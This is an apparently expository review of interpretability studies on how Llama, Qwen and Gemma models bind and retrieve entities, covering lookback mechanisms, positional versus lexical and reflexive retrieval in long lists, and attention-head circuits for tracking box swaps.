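Some CausalToM stories add sentences about who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer about Bob and the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. In their account, the model tags the sentence about who sees whom with a *visibility ID* and copies this ID to later tokens, where it serves as a pointer for fetching information about the observed character.

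*LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, a poster on the same work, gives an example of the test. Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee. Neither can see the other, so when asked what Karen believes is in the jar, the model should answer "unknown". In a second story, Carla can see Bob. The experimenter copies the activations at the sentences about who can see whom from the second story into the first, and the model should now answer "coffee". The stories share no names or objects, so the copied activations would have to represent the visibility relation abstractly.

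Copying the visibility sentences worked between layers 10 and 23. Copying the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only copying both worked. Prakash and colleagues attribute this gap to a mismatch, because copying only one set changes either the address or the pointer but not both.

That explanation fits, but so would a gradual transfer in which each place holds part of what the model needs. It is also unclear what the payload is. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is the order index of the observed character. As evidence, they found that the intervention worked less well when they blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences. They call this part of their account speculative.

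### Llama, Qwen and the models that failed the task

The latest version of the paper, from February 2026, covers two Llama models and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Model | Accuracy, no visibility | Accuracy, visibility | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% | Whole activations and subspaces |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% | Whole activations |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% | Whole activations |
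| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 52.7% | 38.8% | None |

Prakash and colleagues ran interventions only on models that were right more than 80% of the time in both conditions, which excluded Gemma. They did not try a Mistral model. Gemma may still have lookbacks despite its low score, because a model can fail this task for other reasons, such as not following the instructions about "unknown". Without visibility sentences, Qwen2.5-7B was right 28.0% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 94.8%.

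The researchers repeated the exchanges on 80 samples each for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the larger Llama and concluded that both models use the same mechanism, though they show these results only as charts. They lacked the computing power to look for subspaces, so it isn't known whether Qwen's indices occupy a small part of its activations.

They also gave Qwen stories with three characters, three objects and three states, without visibility sentences. This matters because with two events, an exchange can only turn "first" into "second" or the reverse. They again report finding both lookbacks. None of the three models reliably solved the three-character stories with visibility sentences, so they did not test the visibility lookback with three characters. Three events are still few, and retrieval by order becomes unreliable in long lists.

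Unlike most earlier work on text-only Qwen models, these experiments also changed the activations at the attributes in the story. They are the closest anyone has come to repeating Feng and Steinhardt's exchange of attribute tags in a text-only Qwen model.

They repeated some of the tests in Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. The layers were similar, with the pointer of the answer lookback working between layers 33 and 51 and the payload appearing after layer 59. But the directions that encoded the pointer differed considerably between the two datasets. In LLaMA-13b, binding vectors from one task often worked in another. These results don't contradict each other, because the first concerns the final token and the second concerns the passage. They suggest that a model can use the same procedure on two tasks without using the same directions.

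### Lookbacks and binding IDs, claim by claim

| | Binding IDs | Lookbacks |
|---|---|---|
| What the tag is | An abstract ID, perhaps an order index | An order index |
| Does it depend on the word? | No | No |
| How it is stored | As a vector added to the content | In a subspace separate from the content |
| Tags at the attribute | One, shared with the entity | Copies of the character's and object's indices, plus the attribute's own |
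| How the model finds the attribute | Not specified | Two attention steps |

The first three rows are largely continuous with the 2023 account. Exchanging a subspace assumes, much as additivity does, that one can change the tag without disturbing the content. The lookback account also makes most of the same predictions for the 2023 tests, including factorizability.

The last row is the main addition, and the experiments at the final token support it well.

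CausalToM does not firmly establish that one token carries several tags, because its first character always handles the first object and produces the first state. The three indices at "beer" therefore always agree, and a single tag meaning "first event" would work just as well. A question about Carla and the cup would match the second event, while a question about Bob and the cup would match neither, because Bob belongs to the first event and the cup to the second. One tag shared by three items also worked in Feng and Steinhardt's passages about names, countries and hobbies. Zhou found that the index at the end of the prompt follows the order of the facts, not the order of the names.

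A better test would use stories in which the orders differ, for example one that introduces the cup before the bottle but has Bob fill the bottle first. An experimenter could then change the character's index at "coffee" but not the object's. If the word holds separate tags, the model should no longer retrieve what Carla believes about the cup, but should retrieve an answer for Bob.

### Does the architecture force this solution?

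All three models are transformers, but that architecture may not require this way of binding. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on a different binding task, and its solution was only partly similar.

Each 17-line program consists of assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and ends with a query for a variable's value. To find z, the model has to follow the chain from q to b to 8 and ignore unrelated assignments. A chain can have up to four assignments. The model has 12 layers, 37.8 million weights and rotary embeddings, and reached over 99.9% accuracy on new programs.

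To trace the answer, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain and copied activations from the changed program into the original. In programs where the answer wasn't in the first two lines, the number moved to the token to the right of each equals sign in turn, mostly in layers 6 to 9, and reached the variable in the question around layer 10. One attention head took part in two successive steps, so the network seems to reuse the same representation from line to line. The signal weakened in longer chains, so the later steps are less certain.

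At the token to the right of an equals sign, Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that encode the number and 26 that encode the name of the variable on the left. Exchanging the number directions between programs gave the predicted answer 92.17% of the time, and exchanging the name directions 87.08%. In the language of lookbacks, the number is a payload and the variable's name appears to be its address. That address is the identity of the variable and not its place in the order. It resembles the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found in a multiple-choice task more than it resembles a binding ID. (Wu and colleagues didn't look for an order index as well, so the network could have both.)

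The network also kept a shortcut from early in training. For roughly the first 800 steps, it guessed among the digits and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then rose to 56% because it had learned to answer with the number in the first line or, less often, the second. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top. Accuracy reached 99% only late in training, when the network had learned to follow the chains. Even then, if the answer was in the first line, the network often copied the number straight to the final token in an early layer. So a single network can fetch the same kind of answer by two routes, depending on where the answer is.

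Attention matches queries with keys, which makes lookbacks easy, so it is unsurprising that transformers store an address beside a payload. But the architecture doesn't determine what the address contains. Whether it is an order index or a name seems to depend on the training data. A model trained on programs with 26 possible variable names may use the names, whereas ordinary text has far more names than a model could distinguish as easily. Li and Webb's results are consistent with this, since their networks relied much less on binding IDs when the vocabulary had only five tokens. Their network without attention also shows that tags can work without lookbacks. Gemma and Mistral have the attention heads that lookbacks need, but only interventions on those models can show what the heads match on.

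## Does retrieval by order survive long lists in Gemma and Qwen?

Most of the evidence that models find an attribute by its order index comes from lists of two to seven pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* extended the lists to 20 pairs and found that retrieval by order works well near the beginning and end of a long list but poorly in the middle, where the models depend more on the identity of particular words. The pattern was much the same in Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

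As the lists grew, the models relied less on order, but their accuracy stayed above 98%, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides for their talk on the study. So the models must have had some other way to find the answer.

The nine models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians ("John performed rock music on the piano"). Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b also did eight more, on subjects such as chemistry experiments, sports and Python dictionaries. In nine of the ten tasks, three things belong together instead of two, so the paper uses the term *groups*.

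### Three mechanisms

Suppose the fourth group in a list is "Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The paper distinguishes three kinds of information that the last token of the prompt could hold just before the model retrieves "tea".

The last token could hold the order index, "fourth", and the model would then take the drink from the fourth group. This is the *positional mechanism*, which the lookback account also describes. The token could instead hold "Tim", and the model would look for the word that the list links to Tim. The paper calls this the *lexical mechanism*. Or the token could hold a pointer to "tea" itself, which the model would follow back to that word in the list. This is the *reflexive mechanism*.

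The reflexive mechanism makes more sense for the question "Who loves tea?" than for a question whose answer is "tea", where it seems circular because a model that can already point to "tea" would appear to have the answer. Information flows only forward, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about the later "tea", and the model can't find Tim by looking for a name with "tea" attached. But "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim". On this account, "tea" in the question picks up that pointer from "tea" in the list and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Tim".

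### One patch, four possible answers

In an ordinary question, all three mechanisms lead to the same word. To separate them, the researchers used pairs of lists like these.

| Place | Original list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

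They ran the model on the second list, copied the activation at the last token, and inserted it into the run on the original list. The question for the second list is about Ann, who is in the second group, and the answer is "pie". If the activation carries "second", the model should answer "jam", which is in the second group of the original list. If it carries "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should find "pie" in the third group and give that answer. If it carries nothing relevant, the answer should stay "tea".

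The experiments used the same design with 20 groups and varied the lists so that each mechanism could point to any position. For each model, the researchers patched the last layer at which the copied activation didn't yet contain the answer. In Gemma-2-2b, binding information gathers at the last token in layers 16 to 18, so they used layer 18.

### Lists of twenty

When the inserted order index pointed to the beginning or end of the list, order alone determined Gemma-2-2b's answer. When it pointed to the middle, only about 20% of the answers followed it. Many others followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Some matched none of the three predictions but clustered near the inserted index. For example, an index of ten might produce the answer from the ninth or eleventh group. Order therefore influences more than 20% of the answers, but often too imprecisely to select the right group.

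The 20% also comes from cases where the mechanisms point to different answers, which never happens in an ordinary question. When the order index was set to match one of the other two mechanisms, the pair determined the answer in the great majority of cases. This probably explains how accuracy can stay above 98% with such an imprecise index, since an approximate position and precise information about the word are enough together.

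Which word-based mechanism takes over in the middle of the list depends on which member of a group the question asks for. If it asks for the first member ("Who performed rock music on the piano?"), the model relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism, as one would expect if the first member can't store anything about the later ones. For the last member, it relies mainly on the lexical mechanism, and for the middle member it uses both.

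The researchers tested every number of groups from three to 20 in Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b, and retrieval by order in the middle of the list got steadily worse as they added groups. The number of groups seems to matter much more than the number of tokens, because the results changed only slightly when they padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences to match the length of the list of 20.

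The index may fail in the middle because the model doesn't represent middle positions distinctly. Simple classifiers easily identified the first and last groups from the activations, but they often confused the groups in between, especially in longer lists.

### Do other experiments show the same blurring?

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B with ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer". They took pairs of prompts, copied the last-token activation from each prompt into the other, and checked whether both answers matched those expected from retrieval by order. Only 24% of the pairs passed. The paper analyzes the results differently from the earlier one, but the replication isn't fully independent because Geiger worked on both.

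An algorithm then searched for a set of prompts in which at least 98% of the pairs would pass. It found a set consisting mostly of questions about the first three groups and the last one, and most questions about the fourth to ninth groups fell outside it. When Li and colleagues sorted new prompts by the group's position alone, order correctly predicted 90% of the exchanges within the reliable set. Sorting with a classifier that used features of the model's activations raised this to 98%, so something besides position must affect whether retrieval by order works.

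Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found signs of a blurred index in a different kind of experiment. When they erased CodeLlama-13B's internal signal that an object had been put into a box, the model named an object one place away from the right one in about 80% of the resulting errors. They saw a related effect in Gemma-2-9B, where removing an object from one box affected answers about nearby boxes more than answers about distant ones. Adding two worked examples to the prompt largely eliminated that effect in CodeLlama but not in Gemma.

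For now, the case for a blurred index rests on interventions, because the mistakes models make without them fit it less well. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* found that a pair's place in the list helped predict whether seven models would get it wrong, as a blurred index would suggest. But the wrong answers came from neighboring pairs no more often than chance, and recall was best at the start of the list and didn't recover at the end. One difference is that this test put 256 tokens of filler between the list and the question, which may have removed the advantage of the last pairs but doesn't obviously explain why the errors didn't favor neighboring pairs.

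### A formula for the mixture

The researchers also tried to predict how the patched model divides its probability among the 20 candidates. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the places to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The candidate in group $i$ gets the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

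and the scores are then converted into probabilities. The first term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on the order index. The other two each raise the score of a single candidate, because $\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}$ is 1 for the group to which the lexical mechanism points and 0 for every other group. The width of the bell curve can change along a list of $n$ groups:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\Big(\frac{i_P}{n}\Big)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

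A wider curve makes order much less useful for choosing between neighbors. With $\sigma = 1$, the curve is 0.399 high at the center and 0.242 one place away, a difference of 0.157. With $\sigma = 3$, the heights are 0.133 and 0.126, a difference of only 0.007, so a modest boost from the lexical or reflexive term can determine the answer. The fitted curve was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again toward the end.

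There are $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations of the three places. For each one, the researchers ran 150 interventions and averaged the probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and tested it on the rest. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 parameters, because the lexical and reflexive weights can differ at each place.

They measured the fit with Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 if two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The table gives the scores on the music task for questions about the first, second and third member of a group.

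| Version of the formula | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-7b |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.92 |
| All three, with order as a single point | 0.86 / 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.88 |
| Without the order term | 0.67 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.62 / 0.66 / 0.66 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 / 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.78 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 / 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.90 / 0.90 |
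| Order alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 / 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.78 |
| Order alone, as a single point | 0.42 / 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Equal probability for all groups | 0.44 / 0.57 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.54 |

For Gemma, the full formula averages 0.95, a uniform guess 0.50, and a prediction that puts all its probability on the group at the order index 0.44. The order prediction scores below a uniform guess because the measure heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. For example, if the model gives that group 20% of its probability, the order prediction scores only 0.39.

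Comparing 0.95 with 0.44 exaggerates how much the two additional mechanisms contribute. With order alone, modeled as a bell curve, the average for Gemma is 0.76. So more than half of the improvement comes from letting the order index be imprecise, and the rest comes from adding the lexical and reflexive terms.

The 0.95 describes averages over 150 runs, not the share of the model's answers that the formula predicts. Averaging can hide what happens in each run. The same bell curve could describe a model that strongly favored the ninth group in half the runs and the eleventh in the other half, or one that was split between the two in every run.

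In the model's own scores, the mechanisms also affect one another in ways the formula leaves out. When the lexical mechanism points close to the order index, its effect grows and the effect of order shrinks. When the lexical mechanism points close to the reflexive target, its effect shrinks. The formula fits well without these interactions, so they are probably minor.

The researchers fitted the formula only to Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b, on the music and sports tasks. They didn't fit it to a Llama model or to any of the larger models. The full formula's scores on sports were within 0.01 of those on music.

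### Does the reflexive pointer already contain the answer?

In the example with Ann and Pete, a patched model that answers "pie" might have followed a pointer to "pie". But the copied activation could also have contained the word itself. In that case, the model had already retrieved the answer, and no reflexive mechanism was involved.

To test whether the activation contained the answer itself or a pointer to it, the researchers changed the second list so that its answer didn't occur in the original list. If Ann loves cod in the second list and nobody loves cod in the original, an activation containing the answer should make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the original list.

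When the researchers copied the activation at the layer used in the main experiments, Gemma-2-2b did not output the new word and relied on order instead. When they copied it one layer later, the model did output the new word, so it can name things that aren't in the list. The answer evidently arrives between these two layers.

A second control supports this. Stopping the last token from attending to the target word in the list prevented the model from giving the reflexive answer when done before retrieval, but made no difference one layer later. Together these results are strong evidence for a pointer, at least in Gemma-2-2b.

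### What the words in the list store

The main experiments changed only the activation at the end of the prompt. An appendix to *Mixing Mechanisms* also examines the words in the list. There has been little evidence about these words for Gemma.

In one test, researchers took a prompt such as "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q. Which box is the ball in?" and replaced the activations at "A" and "Q" with those from a list that mentions the same two pairs in reverse order. "A" then carries the index "second", like "ball", so a model that matches by order should answer "box A". This test resembles the 2023 tests that swapped attribute tags.

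In another test, the new activations came from "The ball is in box A and the pen is in box Q". The letters are in the same order as before, so if the model uses binding IDs, their activations should contain the same letters and IDs, and the model should still answer Q. But if the activations for "A" also store "ball", the model should answer A.

Both exchanges, and a similar one for reflexive pointers, worked about as often as the corresponding effects at the last token. So the words in the list carry an order index, and the model uses it. But they also carry the identity of their partners, which is direct binding in Feng and Steinhardt's sense. Factorizability fails to the extent that the model uses those identities, so the 2023 factorizability test should fail more often for pairs in the middle of a list of 20.

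In Gemma-2-2b, the order and lexical information in the list mattered in layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive pointers mattered in layers 6 to 12. The pointers presumably have to be ready earlier because the model must first collect them at the question.

The researchers traced this route by blocking attention between particular tokens. In layers 11 to 16, blocking the last token's attention to the entity named in the question reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking its attention to the token after that entity reduced accuracy to 8%. Most of the information used to answer therefore reaches the last token through the entity in the question.

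For questions about the second member of a group, they also stopped the entity in the question from attending to any entity in the list, at every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. The lexical mechanism can explain this, since it needs only the entity's identity, which the question supplies. An order index explains it less easily, because the index would have had to reach the question through other words, such as the verbs or commas.

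For questions about the first member, the researchers blocked only the attention from the entity in the question to its earlier mention and the token after that mention. Blocking it in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. This drop would be expected if the model needed to collect a reflexive pointer from those tokens, but also if it needed an order index stored at the earlier mention, so the result doesn't show which of the two the model was missing.

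### Filler between the groups

Most real texts don't list facts back to back, so the researchers inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between one group and the next. They chose filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", that contain nothing the model would need to keep track of.

In the box task, Gemma-2-2b used a similar mix of mechanisms even when filler made the text ten times as long. As filler increased, the lexical mechanism weakened, and slightly more answers matched the order index or fell near it. At 10,000 tokens, order information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but was stronger in the second half.

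The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Gemma 2 is an awkward model for testing it. Half of its layers can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, which would cover only about the last eight of the 20 groups here. The 10,000-token text is also longer than the 8,192 tokens Gemma 2 was designed to handle. Either limit could have weakened the order index for early groups. Repeating the test on Qwen2.5-7b, which has no such windows, would help show whether the weakening is a general feature of binding or a result of Gemma's design.

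The results were more stable when the wording varied. With randomly chosen phrasings for each group, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b both showed the usual pattern.

### Gemma, Qwen and Llama compared

All nine models follow the same general pattern. Retrieval by order dominates at the ends of the list, the other two mechanisms become important in the middle, and answers that match none of the three cluster around the order index.

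Retrieval also seems to start at a similar relative depth in different models. In Gemma-2-2b, it begins after layer 18 of 26, roughly two-thirds of the way through. The lookback experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Zhou's experiments on Gemma-3-4B suggest about the same relative depth.

*Mixing Mechanisms* reports the clearest difference within the Qwen family, where the order index has more influence in larger models. Zhou's steering vectors showed no such trend in Qwen2.5, but they added an average difference, which may transfer better in some models than in others. A stronger order index doesn't guarantee better recall. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, recall fell below the halfway mark at 3 pairs in the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, at 10 in the 1.5-billion model and at 16 in the 7-billion model, while the 3-billion model reached the test's limit of 24.

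When the question asks for the first member of a group, removing the reflexive term from the fitted formula lowers Gemma-2-2b's score from 0.95 to 0.69 but Qwen2.5-7b's only from 0.94 to 0.86. The sports task gives nearly the same figures. So Gemma-2-2b seems to depend much more on reflexive pointers here, while Qwen2.5-7b depends more on order. But the Qwen model is more than twice as large, and order matters more in larger Qwen models, so size could account for the difference. Fitting the formula to Gemma-2-9b would be a simple check.

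The shape of the order signal may also differ between the models. In both, the signal is sharp at the ends and broad in the middle, but a bell curve apparently describes the blurring better in Gemma-2-2b than in Qwen2.5-7b. When the researchers replaced the bell curve with the order signal they had measured, the average score on the music task rose from 0.95 to 0.97 for Gemma and from 0.93 to 0.98 for Qwen.

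### Why short lists gave a simpler answer

The results for 20 groups are consistent with the findings for two or three. In a list of two, every pair is either first or last, so the early experiments tested retrieval by order where it works best. With seven pairs, the mistakes in Dai and colleagues' experiments were already one place off, as a slightly imprecise position index would produce.

Some early tests also used lists in which the other mechanisms could not work. In the study of LLaMA-7B and its fine-tuned versions, the experimenters copied signals between lists that had no boxes or objects in common. A pointer to "computer" is useless in a list that doesn't include one. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that Gemma-2-2b uses order instead in such cases, so these tests can make order look like the only mechanism.

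This doesn't apply to the main lookback experiment, because Carla and the cup appeared in both stories and a lexical mechanism could have led the model to "coffee". The model followed the order index anyway, so order overrode word identity when there were two events.

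## Do Gemma and Llama update bindings in the same way?

In the experiments so far, nothing described in the passage changed. A sock that started in a box was still there when the model was asked about it. In real texts things move, so a model has to update bindings as well as find them.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied such updates in two Gemma and two Llama models. They conclude that both families leave the original bindings in place and redirect the lookup when the question is asked, but that their attention heads do this differently. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, at least for a single change, but the evidence for the second is much weaker because most of the contrast comes from one Gemma model.

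### Rewriting the state or redirecting the lookup

In a typical prompt, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. The instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" follows, and then a question about which item Box R contains. The right answer is the sock.

A model could rewrite its whole record as soon as it reads the swap, so that Box R now goes with the sock and Box S with the rabbit. Oh and Demberg call this a *global state update*. Or it could keep the original record and apply the swap only to the lookup, which they call *retrieval conditioned rebinding*. If the three pairs have the IDs 0, 1 and 2, swapping pairs $i$ and $j$ then amounts to a rule $\rho$ for the lookup:

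$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i, \qquad \rho(m) = m \ \text{ for every other pair } m$$

Box R started with ID 0. The rule turns 0 into 1, so the model looks for the object with ID 1, which is the sock. Box T keeps ID 2.

A transformer can't overwrite its earlier record, because it has already computed the activations at "rabbit" when it reads about the swap. To store an updated record, it would have to copy the objects to later tokens, where an experimenter can look for the copies.

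### Following the boxes and the object

Oh and Demberg used pairs of prompts that differed only in the box in the question, the box it swaps with, or the object that is the answer. They copied the activation at one token and one layer from the first prompt into the second and measured how often the model then gave the first prompt's answer.

In later layers of Gemma-2-9B, the identity of the object ("sock") went directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt, without passing through the box labels in the swap sentence. Information about the boxes took a longer route and had its effects mainly at tokens after the swap. This suggests that the model did not build a complete new record at the swap, because "sock" should then have passed through that record.

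In a second test, they changed either the period at the end of the swap sentence or the colon after "Answer". Changing the period affected answers about only one box. Changing the colon had a stronger effect, whichever of the three boxes the question was about. Both tests gave similar results with five boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap, but only in Gemma-2-9B.

The comparison is biased toward the colon, because everything that determines the answer has to reach it, whereas the period is just one token, and a record spread over the whole swap sentence would survive a change there. The model could also do something between the two hypotheses, working out at the swap, before any question, that Box R now has ID 1, and leaving the objects where they are. The object's direct route is equally consistent with this. So the results are good evidence against a full copy of the new state, but they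 don't settle when the tags change. Exchanging the activations at the two box labels in the swap sentence and then asking about each box could show when that happens.

### Five groups of heads

Oh and Demberg used path patching to find the heads responsible, much as the study of LLaMA-7B and its fine-tuned variants did, and sorted the heads into five groups. The table lists the groups in the order information flows through them and gives the number of heads in each group for each model.

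| Group | Proposed role | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Write the box's identity at its label | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Carry it along the swap | 1 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| C | Attend to the box label with the updated binding | 9 | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| B | Read the updated binding and point to the object | 17 | 29 | 20 | 25 |
| A | Attend to the object and raise its score | 11 | 19 | 13 | 8 |

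They then kept only these heads and replaced the output of all the others with averages. An answer counted as right if the correct object scored highest among the candidates, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.33.

| Model | Heads kept | Whole model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
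| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

In all four models, a small share of the heads does most of the updating. It is less clear whether the groups of heads are the same across models, because Oh and Demberg used the roles from the earlier LLaMA-7B circuit as a guide, and their search filled each group with a fixed number of heads before dropping those that contributed less than 1%. Group E ended up empty in two models, and they suggest that the residual stream in those models already contains the information the group would supply.

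Oh and Demberg also tested which groups determine where the model attends. In a second prompt, Box S comes first and holds an egg, Box R comes next and holds a tree, and the two boxes then swap contents. The correct answer to a question about Box R is therefore the egg, the first object in the list. They copied only a group's attention weights at the colon from this prompt into the original one. If those weights select a place in the list, the model's answer should shift toward "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt.

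In Gemma-2-9B, copying Group B's weights raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79, and copying Group A's raised it by 2.17. In a control where the prompts had different objects in the same places, copying Group B's weights raised the logit of the other prompt's object by only 0.26. Group B also directed the lookup in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Llama-3.2-3B.

In the models other than Gemma-2-9B, Group A's weights instead raised the logit of "egg", which Oh and Demberg interpret as a sign that these heads retrieve the answer itself. This interpretation is hard to follow, because they copied only attention weights and the original passage doesn't mention an egg that the heads could retrieve.

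### Moving the tag inside one head

The most direct test of binding IDs here applies the 2023 mean interventions to the queries and keys of single heads instead of to whole activations. If a residual-stream activation is the sum of a content vector $f$ and a binding vector $b$, then each head's key should be $W_K f + W_K b$, and its query should be a similar sum, though rescaling and normalization make both only approximate.

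Oh and Demberg estimated the tags in Group B by averaging over 100 prompts with random words. Let $\mu^Q(k)$ be a head's average query at the colon when the answer has ID $k$, and $\mu^K(k)$ its average key at the box and object of pair $k$. To change ID $i$ into ID $j$, they added

$$\Delta^Q(i \to j) = \mu^Q(j) - \mu^Q(i), \qquad \Delta^K(i \to j) = \mu^K(j) - \mu^K(i)$$

to the query or to the keys. In the keys they exchanged the two IDs, so pair $i$ got ID $j$ and pair $j$ got ID $i$.

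For example, suppose queries and keys contain only a tag, with ID 0 written as $(1,0)$ and ID 1 as $(0,1)$. Answering the question about Box R requires ID 1.

| Edit | Query | Key at "rabbit" | Key at "sock" | Score of "rabbit" | Score of "sock" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| Query | (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | 1 | 0 |
| Keys | (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| Both | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | 0 | 1 |

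Editing either the keys or the query alone makes the head attend to the rabbit, and editing both makes it attend to the sock again. The two edits cancel only if the head compares the query and the keys on the same tag. If the key edit had instead made one token more attractive to every query, changing the query as well would not undo the effect. The 2023 test used the same logic when it exchanged the IDs of both names and countries.

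The first number in each cell is the change in attention, measured as the log of the ratio between attention to the wrong pair and attention to the right one. A value of 2.66 means this ratio rose about 14-fold. The second number is the change in the output, measured as the difference between the two objects' logits.

| Edit | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
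| Random vector | −0.28 / 0.48 | −0.12 / −0.69 | −0.10 / 0.21 | 0.17 / 1.02 |
| Query | 2.66 / 4.25 | 0.26 / 0.41 | −0.46 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.83 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 / 3.51 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 1.32 / 1.03 | 1.20 / 2.92 |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 / 0.04 | −0.33 / −0.05 | 2.23 / 0.06 | 1.59 / −0.02 |
| Keys of objects only | 2.25 / 4.35 | 0.87 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 2.70 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 / 1.57 | −0.04 / −0.49 | 1.69 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 1.05 |

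Gemma-2-9B behaves much like the small example. Editing the query or the keys alone moves attention strongly to the wrong pair, while editing both leaves it almost unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the query has no more effect than a random vector. Editing the keys has a clear effect, most of which remains when the query is edited too. Oh and Demberg conclude from these results and a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B that Gemma matches queries with keys, whereas Llama carries the binding mainly in the keys.

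Changing only the box keys moved attention in three of the models but had almost no effect on the output in any of them. The models copy the answer from the object, so extra attention to a box label changes little. The attention numbers alone can therefore be misleading. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the shift of 1.32 seems to come mostly from box labels.

### Is this a difference between families?

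Gemma-3-12B doesn't fit the contrast well. Its query effect is 0.26, a tenth of Gemma-2-9B's. The query edit changed which pair received the most attention in 4% of prompts, compared with 8% for a random vector. Oh and Demberg write that the query edit had the strongest effect on attention in this model, but their table gives a higher value, 0.87, for the object keys. The random vector also changed the output more than any of the real edits did. The two edits do cancel, but their effects were very small to begin with.

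The choice of heads may partly explain this. In Gemma-2-9B, all but one of the Group B heads are in layers 21 to 32 of 42. In Gemma-3-12B, they are scattered from layer 0 to layer 46 of 48. A head in layer 0 cannot be following a pointer at the colon, because nothing from the question has reached the colon yet. Averaging over such heads would make any real effect look smaller.

The Llama results are also less clear than they appear from the attention numbers alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the keys changed the output by 2.92, while editing both changed it by 1.05, about the same as the random vector's 1.02. By this measure the effect does cancel, and more completely than in Gemma-2-9B, where editing both changed the output by 1.57, compared with 0.48 for the random vector.

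A more basic problem is that keys alone can't determine the answer. The model computes the keys at "rabbit" and "sock" before it processes the question, so they are the same whichever box the question is about. If a head attends to different objects for different questions, the difference must come from its query. Llama's queries must therefore contain something that selects the pair, and the query edit apparently missed it. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that average differences can miss a tag that the model stores nonlinearly or spreads over several subspaces. If the query edit misses the tag, there is no reason to expect cancellation, so the 0.98 is weak evidence on whether the head matches tags.

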